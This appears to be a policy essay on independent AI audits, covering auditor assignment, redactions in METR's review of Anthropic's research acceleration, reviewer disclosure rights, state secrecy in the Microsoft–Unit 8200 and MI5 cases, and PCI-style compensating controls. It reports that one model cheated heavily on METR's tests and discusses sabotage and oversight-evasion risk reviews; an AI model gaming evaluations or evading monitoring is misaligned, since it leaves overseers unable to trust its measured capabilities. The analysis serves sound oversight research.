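The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system close to Gujarat's. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit as a neutral intermediary. Cost would be a minor obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million or more, so auditing five developers once a year would cost at least $5 million annually, a small fraction of what METR alone has raised.

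Because the fees are optional, however, a developer that didn't want an assigned auditor could stay out and hire its own, a choice Gujarat's plants did not have. A clearinghouse would need either a legal duty to take part or an equally effective incentive, such as making participation a condition of selling to the government.

The other objection is that whoever runs the pool gains the influence the company has lost. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence, which is one reason it wants private auditors to do the work. But a government that ran the pool could still send a hostile auditor to a developer it disliked, or a friendly one to its own ministry.

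Random assignment helps because it limits what an official can do in a single case. Suppose three of 12 accredited auditors are lenient. A company that knew which three could pick one of them, but a random draw would produce a lenient auditor 25% of the time, and two in a row about 6% of the time. An official who could not influence the draw might try to change the list. If the government withdrew accreditation from six of the nine strict auditors, the chance of drawing a lenient one would rise to 50%.

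So the list needs as much protection as the draw. The law could require the clearinghouse to give written reasons for removing an auditor, and give the auditor a right to appeal to a court. A budget fixed for several years would make it harder to punish the clearinghouse for one unwelcome report. For reviews of the ministry, the legislature's audit office could keep the list and run the draw instead.

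Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. If only two organisations can assess scheming, it will make a developer's next reviewer only slightly harder to predict. The rules could still bar the developer from setting the fee or dismissing the reviewer, however few auditors there are.

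## How much can a company withhold before a review stops informing the public?

Even if the company neither chose nor pays the reviewer, the public may still learn little from a review if the company removes most of the evidence before publication. All the arrangements that frontier developers have accepted so far give the company some say over the published text. The harm from deletions depends less on how much the company removes than on whether readers can still check the reviewer's conclusion.

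### Reasons for secrecy

A company can have at least six reasons for keeping part of a review from the public. The table applies them to the invented developer, banks and ministry.

| Reason | Example | Who accepts it as grounds for redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Security | A gap in the developer's monitoring that an attacker could use | All four positions, at least until the developer has fixed the gap |
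| Misuse | A prompt that makes the banks' system approve fraudulent loans | All four positions |
| Personal data | Claimants' medical and financial records | All four positions, although approved researchers may need to see the records in private |
| Trade secrets | How the developer trained its stronger version | Companies and several state laws; supporters of deep access and of public evidence accept it only within limits |
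| Legal exposure | A lawyer's advice on whether the ministry's screening is lawful | Anthropic's terms, for legally privileged material |
| Embarrassment | The share of refusals that officials reverse | Nobody |

Most of the dispute is about trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer remove sensitive material as long as it left unwelcome findings in place. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow removals only to protect a short list of critical interests, and only for a limited time.

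Embarrassment is not an accepted reason to withhold a finding, but a company can usually give another one. The developer could, for example, remove the share of refusals that officials reverse by calling it customer data. A reasonable test is whether publishing the passage would help anyone cause harm, copy the product or identify a person. The reversal figure would not, so this test would not justify removing it.

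### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, published on 5 November 2026, is the fullest example of a heavily redacted review. It is also the closest published case to a review of power. If one developer's models began improving twice as fast as before while a rival's kept to the old pace, the first developer's lead would grow each year by a year of progress at the old pace.

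Anthropic invited METR to do the work while preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks conducting about fifteen interviews and examining internal data. The data included employee surveys (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR got more access than it had expected (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR saw the scores of unreleased models but did not ask to try the models itself.

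Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if it has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR was very uncertain about the figure and would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 times or three times the old one.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate of growth, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. The 1.4 figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores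 were too low, or that its competitors tune their models more closely to the tests. Anthropic's best models are also nearing the top score on many of the tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher said AI had let staff try many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to program. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Researchers may still wait a week for the result of an experiment that now takes an hour to set up.

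Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate. Inside access to the scores of unreleased models makes that argument much harder to sustain. In Mowshowitz's account, adding the latest of these scores raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

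### What readers cannot see

METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR then published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These gaps affect some of METR's conclusions much more than others.

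| Question | What readers can see | What readers cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | The index, its uncertainty and the effect of other assumptions | Key intermediate measures; estimates of algorithmic progress |
| How much of this is due to AI? | METR's guess of 80%, some researchers' comments and the informal polls | Figures for the separate stages of training |
| Will the pace keep rising? | METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck over the next year | Details of possible bottlenecks; Anthropic's forecasts |

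A sceptic can use METR's published numbers to dispute the answer to the first question, but has almost no published evidence for challenging the answer to the last. The last question matters most for power because its answer affects whether a lead will grow. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the details could help rival developers, but did not endorse it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Anthropic gave the same two reasons on 4 December in its reply to Byrne, the chair of the British parliamentary committee. It broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, refused to hand over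 the full report, and called the difficulty of verifying METR's work "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and said Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. Mowshowitz has urged the US Congress to subpoena the full report.

Anthropic's reason for keeping its methods secret is serious if faster rivals would make AI more dangerous. But secrecy also preserves Anthropic's lead, and a review of power would examine such private leads. A developer could cite the value of its lead as grounds for hiding how large the lead is. The reason also supports withholding methods more strongly than withholding measurements. A rival who learned that one stage of training had become, say, 40% more efficient would know that the improvement was possible but not how to achieve it.

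A company can also withhold evidence from the reviewer, which leaves no redaction in the text. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. Readers know about the change only because METR disclosed it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers the company's own measure of how it allocates computing, and the company plans for outside evaluators to monitor measures of this kind. Until they do, readers must rely on the company's own account.

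The redacted assessment still contained enough numbers for a reader to dispute Anthropic's account of itself. Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading the public assessment, Cotra (2026) thought Anthropic had already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). She had neither worked on the project nor seen the unredacted text. She could be wrong, since an unusually slow period before late 2025 would exaggerate the later rise.

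### Two versions of one risk report

Readers can at least see that something is missing when a report is visibly redacted, but they may not notice that a selective summary leaves anything out. Anthropic wrote public and private versions of its August 2026 risk report, and METR saw both for the review it published alongside its assessment.

In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) passed this on to investors as the company's view. According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly be above two. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied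 an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

This factor compares research with and without AI's help, while METR's headline estimate compares the pace of improvement with an earlier pace, so the two may differ. Anthropic's public sentence was also defensible, because its best guess was a figure below two. But a reader could take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 as easily as 1.97. Anthropic could have written "about two, probably a little less" without giving rivals any useful detail about its methods.

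Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed this out. A year earlier, METR had made a similar comparison of redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and judged the redactions justified on balance. A reviewer can make such comparisons fairly quickly, and they reveal withholding that the public could not otherwise detect.

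### Terms and removals

METR has worked under very different terms. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before publication. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide what METR disclosed of their non-public evidence, but they had no editorial control. The table compares these two reviews with four of METR's reviews of Anthropic.

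| METR's work in 2026 | Access | Company's control | What the company removed or kept private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | The unredacted risk report and other non-public evidence | Anthropic could redact the public version of its own report | Passages of Anthropic's report, which METR's review discusses |
| Agents inside four companies (February to March) | Internal models, their written reasoning and non-public evidence | Approval of which non-public evidence METR disclosed | Nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise |
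| Automated research, February risk report (May) | Additional non-public material | Anthropic decided what its own report included | No specific redactions for METR to comment on, but much of the evidence stayed private |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | The model with and without safeguards, its written reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to questions | Approval of the whole text | No conclusions, according to METR |
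| Misalignment, August risk report (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto over publication; right to redact anything | Nothing |
| Pace of research (November) | Internal data and interviews | Right to redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The last column is a poor guide to how much the public learned from each review. The May review had no redactions to discuss, yet METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have left that evidence out. The November assessment was published without most of its best evidence, but readers still learned from it how unreleased models were improving.

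OpenAI had the power to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, but METR still published unflattering results. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested in the same way. The cheating also spoiled the main measurement, an estimate of the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. By publishing all three figures instead of one, METR let readers see that none was reliable.

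METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking for confidential details, not judging the conclusions, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

When a company can block publication of a review, readers cannot tell whether it has done so, because they see only the published reviews. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, four turn out badly, and it blocks three of those. The public sees six good reviews and one bad one, so the failure rate appears to be 14% when it is actually 40%.

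### Telling readers what is missing

As a partial remedy, Apollo Research has negotiated with OpenAI the right to tell the public what it could not see, publish or conclude as a reviewer. Apollo calls this right meta-transparency and describes it in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) as an essential part of the agreement.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms between OpenAI and Apollo. Apollo will publish two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. METR had a similar right at Anthropic, which is why the public knows how much of the best evidence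 is missing.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report what access it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Under the same publication rule, a reviewer of the invented developer could publicly describe how the ministry's system behaved but not how the stronger in-house version did, which would be a severe loss for a review of power.

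Apollo has already spoken publicly about limits on its work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions. The pilot still had months to run, so OpenAI had time to widen access, which it would not have had if Apollo had waited to disclose the limits in its final report.

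A reviewer's right to comment on redactions does not fully solve the problem. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted material. It also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Readers who learn that evidence is missing still do not know whether it would support or weaken the review's conclusions.

### When the evidence is a conversation

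Apollo's agreement bars it from publishing information from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer tells an evaluator that colleagues changed a government ministry's AI system twice last spring without approval. The evaluator could look for the changes in the update log or ask the developer to confirm them. If the log showed neither change and the developer declined to confirm them, the evaluator could report the refusal and how it affected the review's conclusions, but not the changes themselves.

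There are good reasons for such a rule. Engineers can be wrong about work outside their own team, and a company will find it harder to disown a formal statement than an informal remark. The rule also encourages evaluators to rely on records, which someone else can check later.

However, a company is least likely to attest to the statements that would damage it most. If it declined, readers would not know whether the statement was false or was true and embarrassing. In a small team, asking for attestation could also reveal who had talked, so engineers who understood the rule might say less.

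The attestation rule works better for facts than for opinions. A company can attest that someone changed a system on a certain date. But METR's assessment of Anthropic included one researcher's view that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. Anthropic could hardly have attested to that, since its staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration was due to AI. The disagreement among researchers was still useful evidence of the uncertainty. A better rule might let evaluators publish opinions without attestation if they labelled them as opinions and did not identify the speaker.

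### How much a reviewer's word is worth

When a company withholds the evidence, readers have to decide how much to trust the reviewer's verdict. Suppose developers make 200 claims of low risk, half of them true. A strict reviewer endorses 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, for a total of 90 true claims and 20 false ones. For a reader who knows only that this reviewer endorsed a claim, the chance that it is true rises from 50% to 90 in 110, or about 82%.

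A lenient reviewer endorses 95% of true claims and 70% of false ones. Given 100 of each, it would endorse 95 true claims and 70 false ones, so its endorsement raises the chance that a claim is true to only 95 in 165, or about 58%. A strict reviewer and a lenient one might publish identical reports, with the same conclusion and the same redactions. A reader who thought the reviewer equally likely to be strict or lenient would put the chance at about 67%.

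If the developer publishes the evidence, the reader depends much less on the reviewer. Suppose the evidence is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Anyone able to assess it can go from 50% to 80% confidence in the claim without knowing anything about the reviewer. If the developer withholds the evidence, any change in the reader's confidence depends entirely on the reviewer's reliability.

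The same figures show that criticism from a lenient reviewer deserves attention. The chance that a claim is true falls to 11% when the strict reviewer refuses to endorse it, and to 14% when the lenient one refuses. So a reader who suspects METR of being too friendly to Anthropic should still take seriously METR's view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

Real reviewers' error rates are unknown, and their verdicts are seldom a plain yes or no. But readers have sometimes been able to check part of METR's reasons for agreeing with Anthropic. In March, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. In May, METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's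 conclusion about automated research if it had only had the evidence in the original risk report. It accepted the conclusion partly because of its own tests, and partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating any key field. Readers could look for such reports themselves, but they have no similar way to check the redacted evidence about the pace of research.

### Removing less

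A company can often protect a secret by publishing a less detailed version of it. For instance, the invented developer could publish that three of the twelve people who can change the ministry's system answer to no one there, without naming any of the twelve. It could also give a range in place of an exact figure that rivals might use.

The reviewer could also mark which facts each conclusion depends on. Suppose a trial left 6,000 claimants waiting, and the reviewer concludes from this that the ministry could not manage for a month without the developer. The developer could remove forty pages of prices and contract terms without weakening that conclusion, but if it removed the figure of 6,000, readers could not check the conclusion and would have to trust the reviewer.

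Most commercial secrets also lose value with time. METR estimates that in the past year Anthropic made roughly as much progress as two years would have brought at the old pace, so details of how it trained a model in 2026 may lose their value to rivals sooner than such details once did. But faster progress also makes delay more harmful to the public. Brinsa argues that oversight either happens or fails to happen in the time between an internal advance and its disclosure. If a redaction expired after a year, readers would see the evidence too late to influence the model's release, but they could compare it with the reviewer's conclusions to decide how far to trust that reviewer's next verdict.

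## When the secret belongs to the state

A company can choose to share its own commercial secrets, but not those of a customer that is an army, a police force or an intelligence service. The developer and its reviewer may both be barred from examining how such a customer uses the system, and an employee who reveals it could be prosecuted. These customers also hold the power that most needs checking, because the law lets them watch, detain and in some cases kill people.

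### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The best-documented example involves Microsoft, which sells cloud storage and AI services to Israel's Ministry of Defense. Early in 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military used Microsoft's Azure cloud to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance. According to the agency's account in Fortune, the military could then cross-check the results with its own AI targeting systems. Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to investigate further. In May, after interviews with dozens of employees, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms of service. It also said it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds.

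Three months later, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, gave a very different account. Drawing on leaked company documents and 11 sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, it reported that Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls onto Azure. Before the move, the unit's own servers had held the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. An assessment of power needs this kind of before-and-after evidence.

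The leaked documents suggested that Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the reporters could not tell how much belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used its recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

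The Israeli military replied that its agreements with companies are legally supervised and that it follows international law in countering terrorism. It later denied working with Microsoft on storing or processing data. Microsoft said it had not known of any surveillance of civilians and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to lead a second review, with help from technical consultants.

Seven weeks after the press reports, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had found evidence supporting parts of them, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then cut off specified cloud and AI services to a unit within the ministry.

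### What the reviewers could not open

Neither Microsoft nor Covington listened to any recordings or opened any other customer files. Microsoft has good reason for this rule, because a cloud company that read its customers' files whenever someone accused them would have worrying power of its own. The reviewers instead used Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Storage records can show that a customer keeps thousands of terabytes, but not whether the files are phone calls or drone footage. If the developer in the invented case sold its system to an intelligence service on similar terms, it might be able to count the service's queries without knowing whether they were about terrorists or journalists.

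The second review found evidence under the same rule, so the rule does not fully explain why the first found nothing. The second review had more precise allegations to check. The first also relied on assurances from staff in Israel, according to Arab News' *Unit 8200 uses Azure cloud service to store millions of phone calls*, which cites the Guardian. Globes' *Microsoft president* reported that senior managers came to suspect some of those employees of concealing how Unit 8200 used Azure.

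Microsoft has since begun to re-examine how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries. An employee with a clearance from the customer's government may be forbidden to tell headquarters what the customer is doing, so staff assurances could be unreliable even when nobody intends to deceive.

The journalists succeeded because people inside the unit broke its secrecy and explained what the recordings were for. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources with information that Microsoft could not access. The lawyers could search company records that no reporter had a right to see, and their findings gave Microsoft grounds to act against an important customer. Microsoft probably would not have ordered the second review without the press reports, since the first had cleared the ministry.

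The public has still not seen Covington's report. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, gives the same findings as Smith's announcement and does not explain why the first review missed them. In May, EFF, a digital-rights group, complained that Microsoft had not disclosed exactly which services it had suspended. The head of Microsoft Israel left that month. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* attributes the departure to a review of the branch's work with the ministry, including how reliably the branch reported to headquarters. The summary omits this too, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) points out.

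Cutting off the services may have made little difference to the people whose calls Unit 8200 recorded, since sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's other measures include stricter reviews before it signs national-security contracts and an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns. Reviewing a contract before signing is useful because the supplier can still ask what the system is for and decline the contract if it gets no answer.

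### Reviewers with security clearance

Democracies do not leave the checking of secret work entirely to suppliers and journalists. They also give some overseers access to secrets.

| Overseer | Who appoints them | What they can do | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inspectors general | For most large agencies, the president with the Senate's consent | Examine an agency's records and recommend changes; the heads of some security agencies can block an investigation but must tell Congress | Unclassified reports or summaries |
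| US congressional intelligence committees | Party leaders in each chamber | Question officials, demand documents and influence budgets | Some open hearings and declassified reports |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | The prime minister, who must choose a serving or former senior judge | Approve or refuse warrants and inspect the bodies that use them | An annual report, from which the prime minister may remove sensitive material |
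| UK special advocates | The government's law officers | See secret evidence in court and argue for the person who cannot see it | The open part of the judgment |

American inspectors general have shown that an insider can expose errors that a secret court missed. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all four applications after hearing only the government's side. But the president can dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 of them without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

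Congressional committees have had similarly mixed results. In 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a roughly 500-page summary of a much longer classified study of the CIA's use of torture. While the committee was preparing the study, CIA officers improperly accessed its computer files.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner is harder to remove, because dismissing a commissioner before the end of a renewable three-year term normally takes a vote in both Houses of Parliament. The commissioner and a team of other senior judges must normally approve a minister's warrant for intrusive surveillance before it takes effect. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees about 600 public authorities. Its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records 393 inspections and more than 300,000 authorised applications and warrants that year.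 IPCO has also started using a framework during inspections to identify uses of AI within its remit.

Its funding comes through the Home Office, whose minister signs many of the warrants that the judges review. The allocation for 2025–26 was £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, although applications for communications data (records of who contacted whom and when) rose by 31.5% between 2020 and 2024.

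The commissioner can insist on access and changes, whereas an invited evaluator could only complain. In 2023 the foreign secretary denied him certain documents, the first refusal by any public authority. He challenged the decision, and the government released the documents in September 2024. IPCO has also forced changes at MI5, Britain's domestic security service, which had stored and analysed data in computer systems that carried serious legal risks. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* describes 48 days of investigation at MI5, which put very substantial resources into fixing the problem. However, MI5 did not brief the commissioner until February 2019, although it had understood the main risks by January 2018 at the latest. IPCO had complained about this delay in its previous annual report.

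### The inspectors who were right

IPCO's worst documented failure began in 2020, when MI5 tried to stop the BBC from running a story about a violent neo-Nazi, now known as Agent X. In a phone call, MI5 told a reporter that the man was one of its informants, which broke its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its agents are. MI5 later told three courts that it had kept to the policy, and used the policy to withhold key evidence from X's former partner, who had brought a claim against MI5.

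IPCO inspectors examined the files in 2022 and concluded, correctly, that MI5 had told the BBC. *Statement from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office* (2025) describes what happened next. The inspectors sent MI5 a draft to fact-check, as they normally do, and MI5 firmly denied the disclosure. The commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, asked for documents from the time. MI5 could not produce any, but repeated its assurances and supplied evidence it had prepared for a court case. IPCO then removed the finding.

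The final report went further and, according to the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*, wrongly described an agreed plan not to disclose X's role. IPCO has defended its report, arguing that the disclosure was immaterial to its oversight because MI5 should have kept a clear record whatever it had decided. IPCO strengthened its criticism of MI5's record-keeping but deleted the finding that contradicted what MI5 was telling the courts.

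The truth came out because the reporter had taken part in the phone call. In July 2025 the High Court found that MI5 had misled two branches of that court, a specialist tribunal, IPCO and the BBC's special advocates. BBC's *Judges order 'robust' inquiry into MI5 false evidence* reports that the judges thought the facts seemed to have been "extracted from, not volunteered by, MI5". All of these overseers had access to secrets, but they were not several independent checks because they relied on the same account from MI5.

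The prime minister then ordered an investigation, which the deputy commissioner led. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) says the investigation found that the officer who spoke to the BBC knew throughout what he had done, and that others in MI5 also knew, but a false account took hold anyway. The government and the courts received a secret version of the report, and the public received an open one. Lawless's *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026) reports that the home secretary promised urgent action to strengthen oversight.

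The case shows a weakness in letting the reviewed body check a draft, which commercial reviewers also allow. Such checks are useful for correcting a reviewer's mistakes, but an agency should not be able to remove a finding without documents to support its correction. IPCO could have kept the inspectors' conclusion and printed MI5's denial beside it.

### Secret and opaque at once

The inspectors reached the right answer because MI5's files contained a written record authorising the disclosure. If an AI system had picked someone out for surveillance, the file might contain only a score.

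Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House national-security lawyer, examines this problem in *The Double Black Box* (2025). The first black box is official secrecy, which hides what security agencies do from the public. The second is an AI system whose reasoning even its users may not understand. Deeks argues that each makes the other more harmful. Secrecy keeps out the independent researchers who might find a system's errors, so the public depends on cleared officials, lawyers and legislators to find them. When the system's reasoning is opaque, those people struggle to judge whether a decision was lawful or competent, or to hold anyone responsible for it.

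According to press accounts summarised by The Decoder, Lavender, an Israeli military AI system, scored people by how likely they were to be militants and at one point had flagged up to 37,000. One source said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was male. At that rate, checking all 37,000 would take about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks for one person. The Israeli military disputes this account and says such systems help analysts without replacing human decisions. An inspector with security clearance could test part of that reply by examining how long officers spent on each case, but would still need to find out why the system had given a person a high score and how often such scores were wrong.

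Deeks suggests several substitutes for public scrutiny. One is a law for high-risk uses of AI, modelled on the American rules for covert action, which require the president to approve an operation in writing and notify the congressional intelligence committees. Agencies' own lawyers and inspectors general could do more of the checking if they had technical help. Technology companies can also set conditions on what they supply, and allied governments can do the same when they share intelligence or fight alongside the United States.

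Presidential approval would at least prevent a dangerous system from spreading through an agency without anyone senior taking responsibility. It would do less to check power, since the president may be the one gaining power. The committees would know about the system but could not tell voters, and they might not understand it any better than the agency did.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that government agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use in official decisions, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A cleared inspector could compare an agency's assurances with a classified dossier. Caputo notes that US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their latest inventory. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from that inventory, so the public has no comparable count for them.

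The United States would also struggle to copy Britain's commissioner. Caputo reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. An American equivalent with that protection would probably have to belong to Congress or the courts.

### What a supplier can refuse

Microsoft could drop a foreign military unit as a customer without much fear of punishment. A supplier that tries to limit its own government is in a weaker position. In 2026, Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

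The courts have disagreed about the government's response. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

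The government has a serious argument. Soldiers may come to depend on a model during an operation, and a company could endanger them by changing or withdrawing it. Voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, so the government can reasonably ask why a supplier should decide which lawful uses of force or surveillance to allow. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute made a similar point about Microsoft, telling Globes that cloud companies were becoming "de facto regulators of countries". A reviewer of the invented developer would list its similar control over the ministry as a power asymmetry.

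That argument is strongest against a supplier's hidden or unilateral control, such as a remote switch or an update the customer has not tested. It is weaker against a written condition that both sides know about before the work begins, because the government can plan around it or buy elsewhere. A reviewer could examine the two separately, and a supplier could give up the switch but keep the condition.

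Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's conditions, Anthropic would have needed a way to know whether the military was following them on classified systems. Microsoft had insisted for more than two decades that it did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and its standard terms prohibited that use. But Unit 8200 had reportedly been storing the calls on Azure since 2022.

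## Which compensating controls are adequate when full review is impossible?

A full review is sometimes impossible because the reviewer has no right to see a classified system, or because the developer has good reason not to publish how it trained a model. The people who wanted the review then have to decide what to accept instead. Security auditors call such a substitute a compensating control. AI governance has no agreed rules for judging compensating controls, but the payment-card industry does.

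### The rules for payment cards

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) covers businesses that handle card details. A business that cannot meet one of its requirements may use a substitute, on roughly these conditions:

1. The business has a legitimate, documented technical or business reason for not meeting the requirement.
2. The substitute meets the intent and rigour of the requirement and gives a similar level of defence.
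3. It goes beyond what the standard already demands for the same item.
4. It deals with any extra risk that comes from not meeting the requirement.
5. It works now and in the future. It can't make up for a task that the business failed to do last year.
6. An assessor checks it every year, and the business keeps it working in between.

The standard gives the example of administrators' passwords, which must be encrypted when sent across a network. A business that sends them unencrypted can't compensate by demanding more complex passwords, because an eavesdropper can read a complex password as easily as a simple one, and the standard already requires complexity. A business waiting for a supplier to fix a software flaw has better options, because it can isolate the affected machine, let only the devices that need it connect, and monitor all the traffic.

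In the presentation *All About INFI*, O'Connor and Bloomfield, two managers at the PCI Security Standards Council, rule out poor planning and customer convenience as reasons for using a compensating control. The council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* adds that an assessor who helped design a control may not assess it.

Meeting the standard doesn't guarantee safety. The American retailer Target was certified in September 2013, according to its chief executive at the time, and about two months later thieves began stealing some 40 million card numbers from it.

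A full review of a systemic-impact assessment requires access to the evidence, an independent reviewer, and enough publication for outsiders to check the result. Under the payment card industry's rules for compensating controls, a substitute must make up for whichever of these is missing. A developer that withholds its evidence from the public can't compensate by hiring a more eminent reviewer, just as a more complex password doesn't protect against an eavesdropper.

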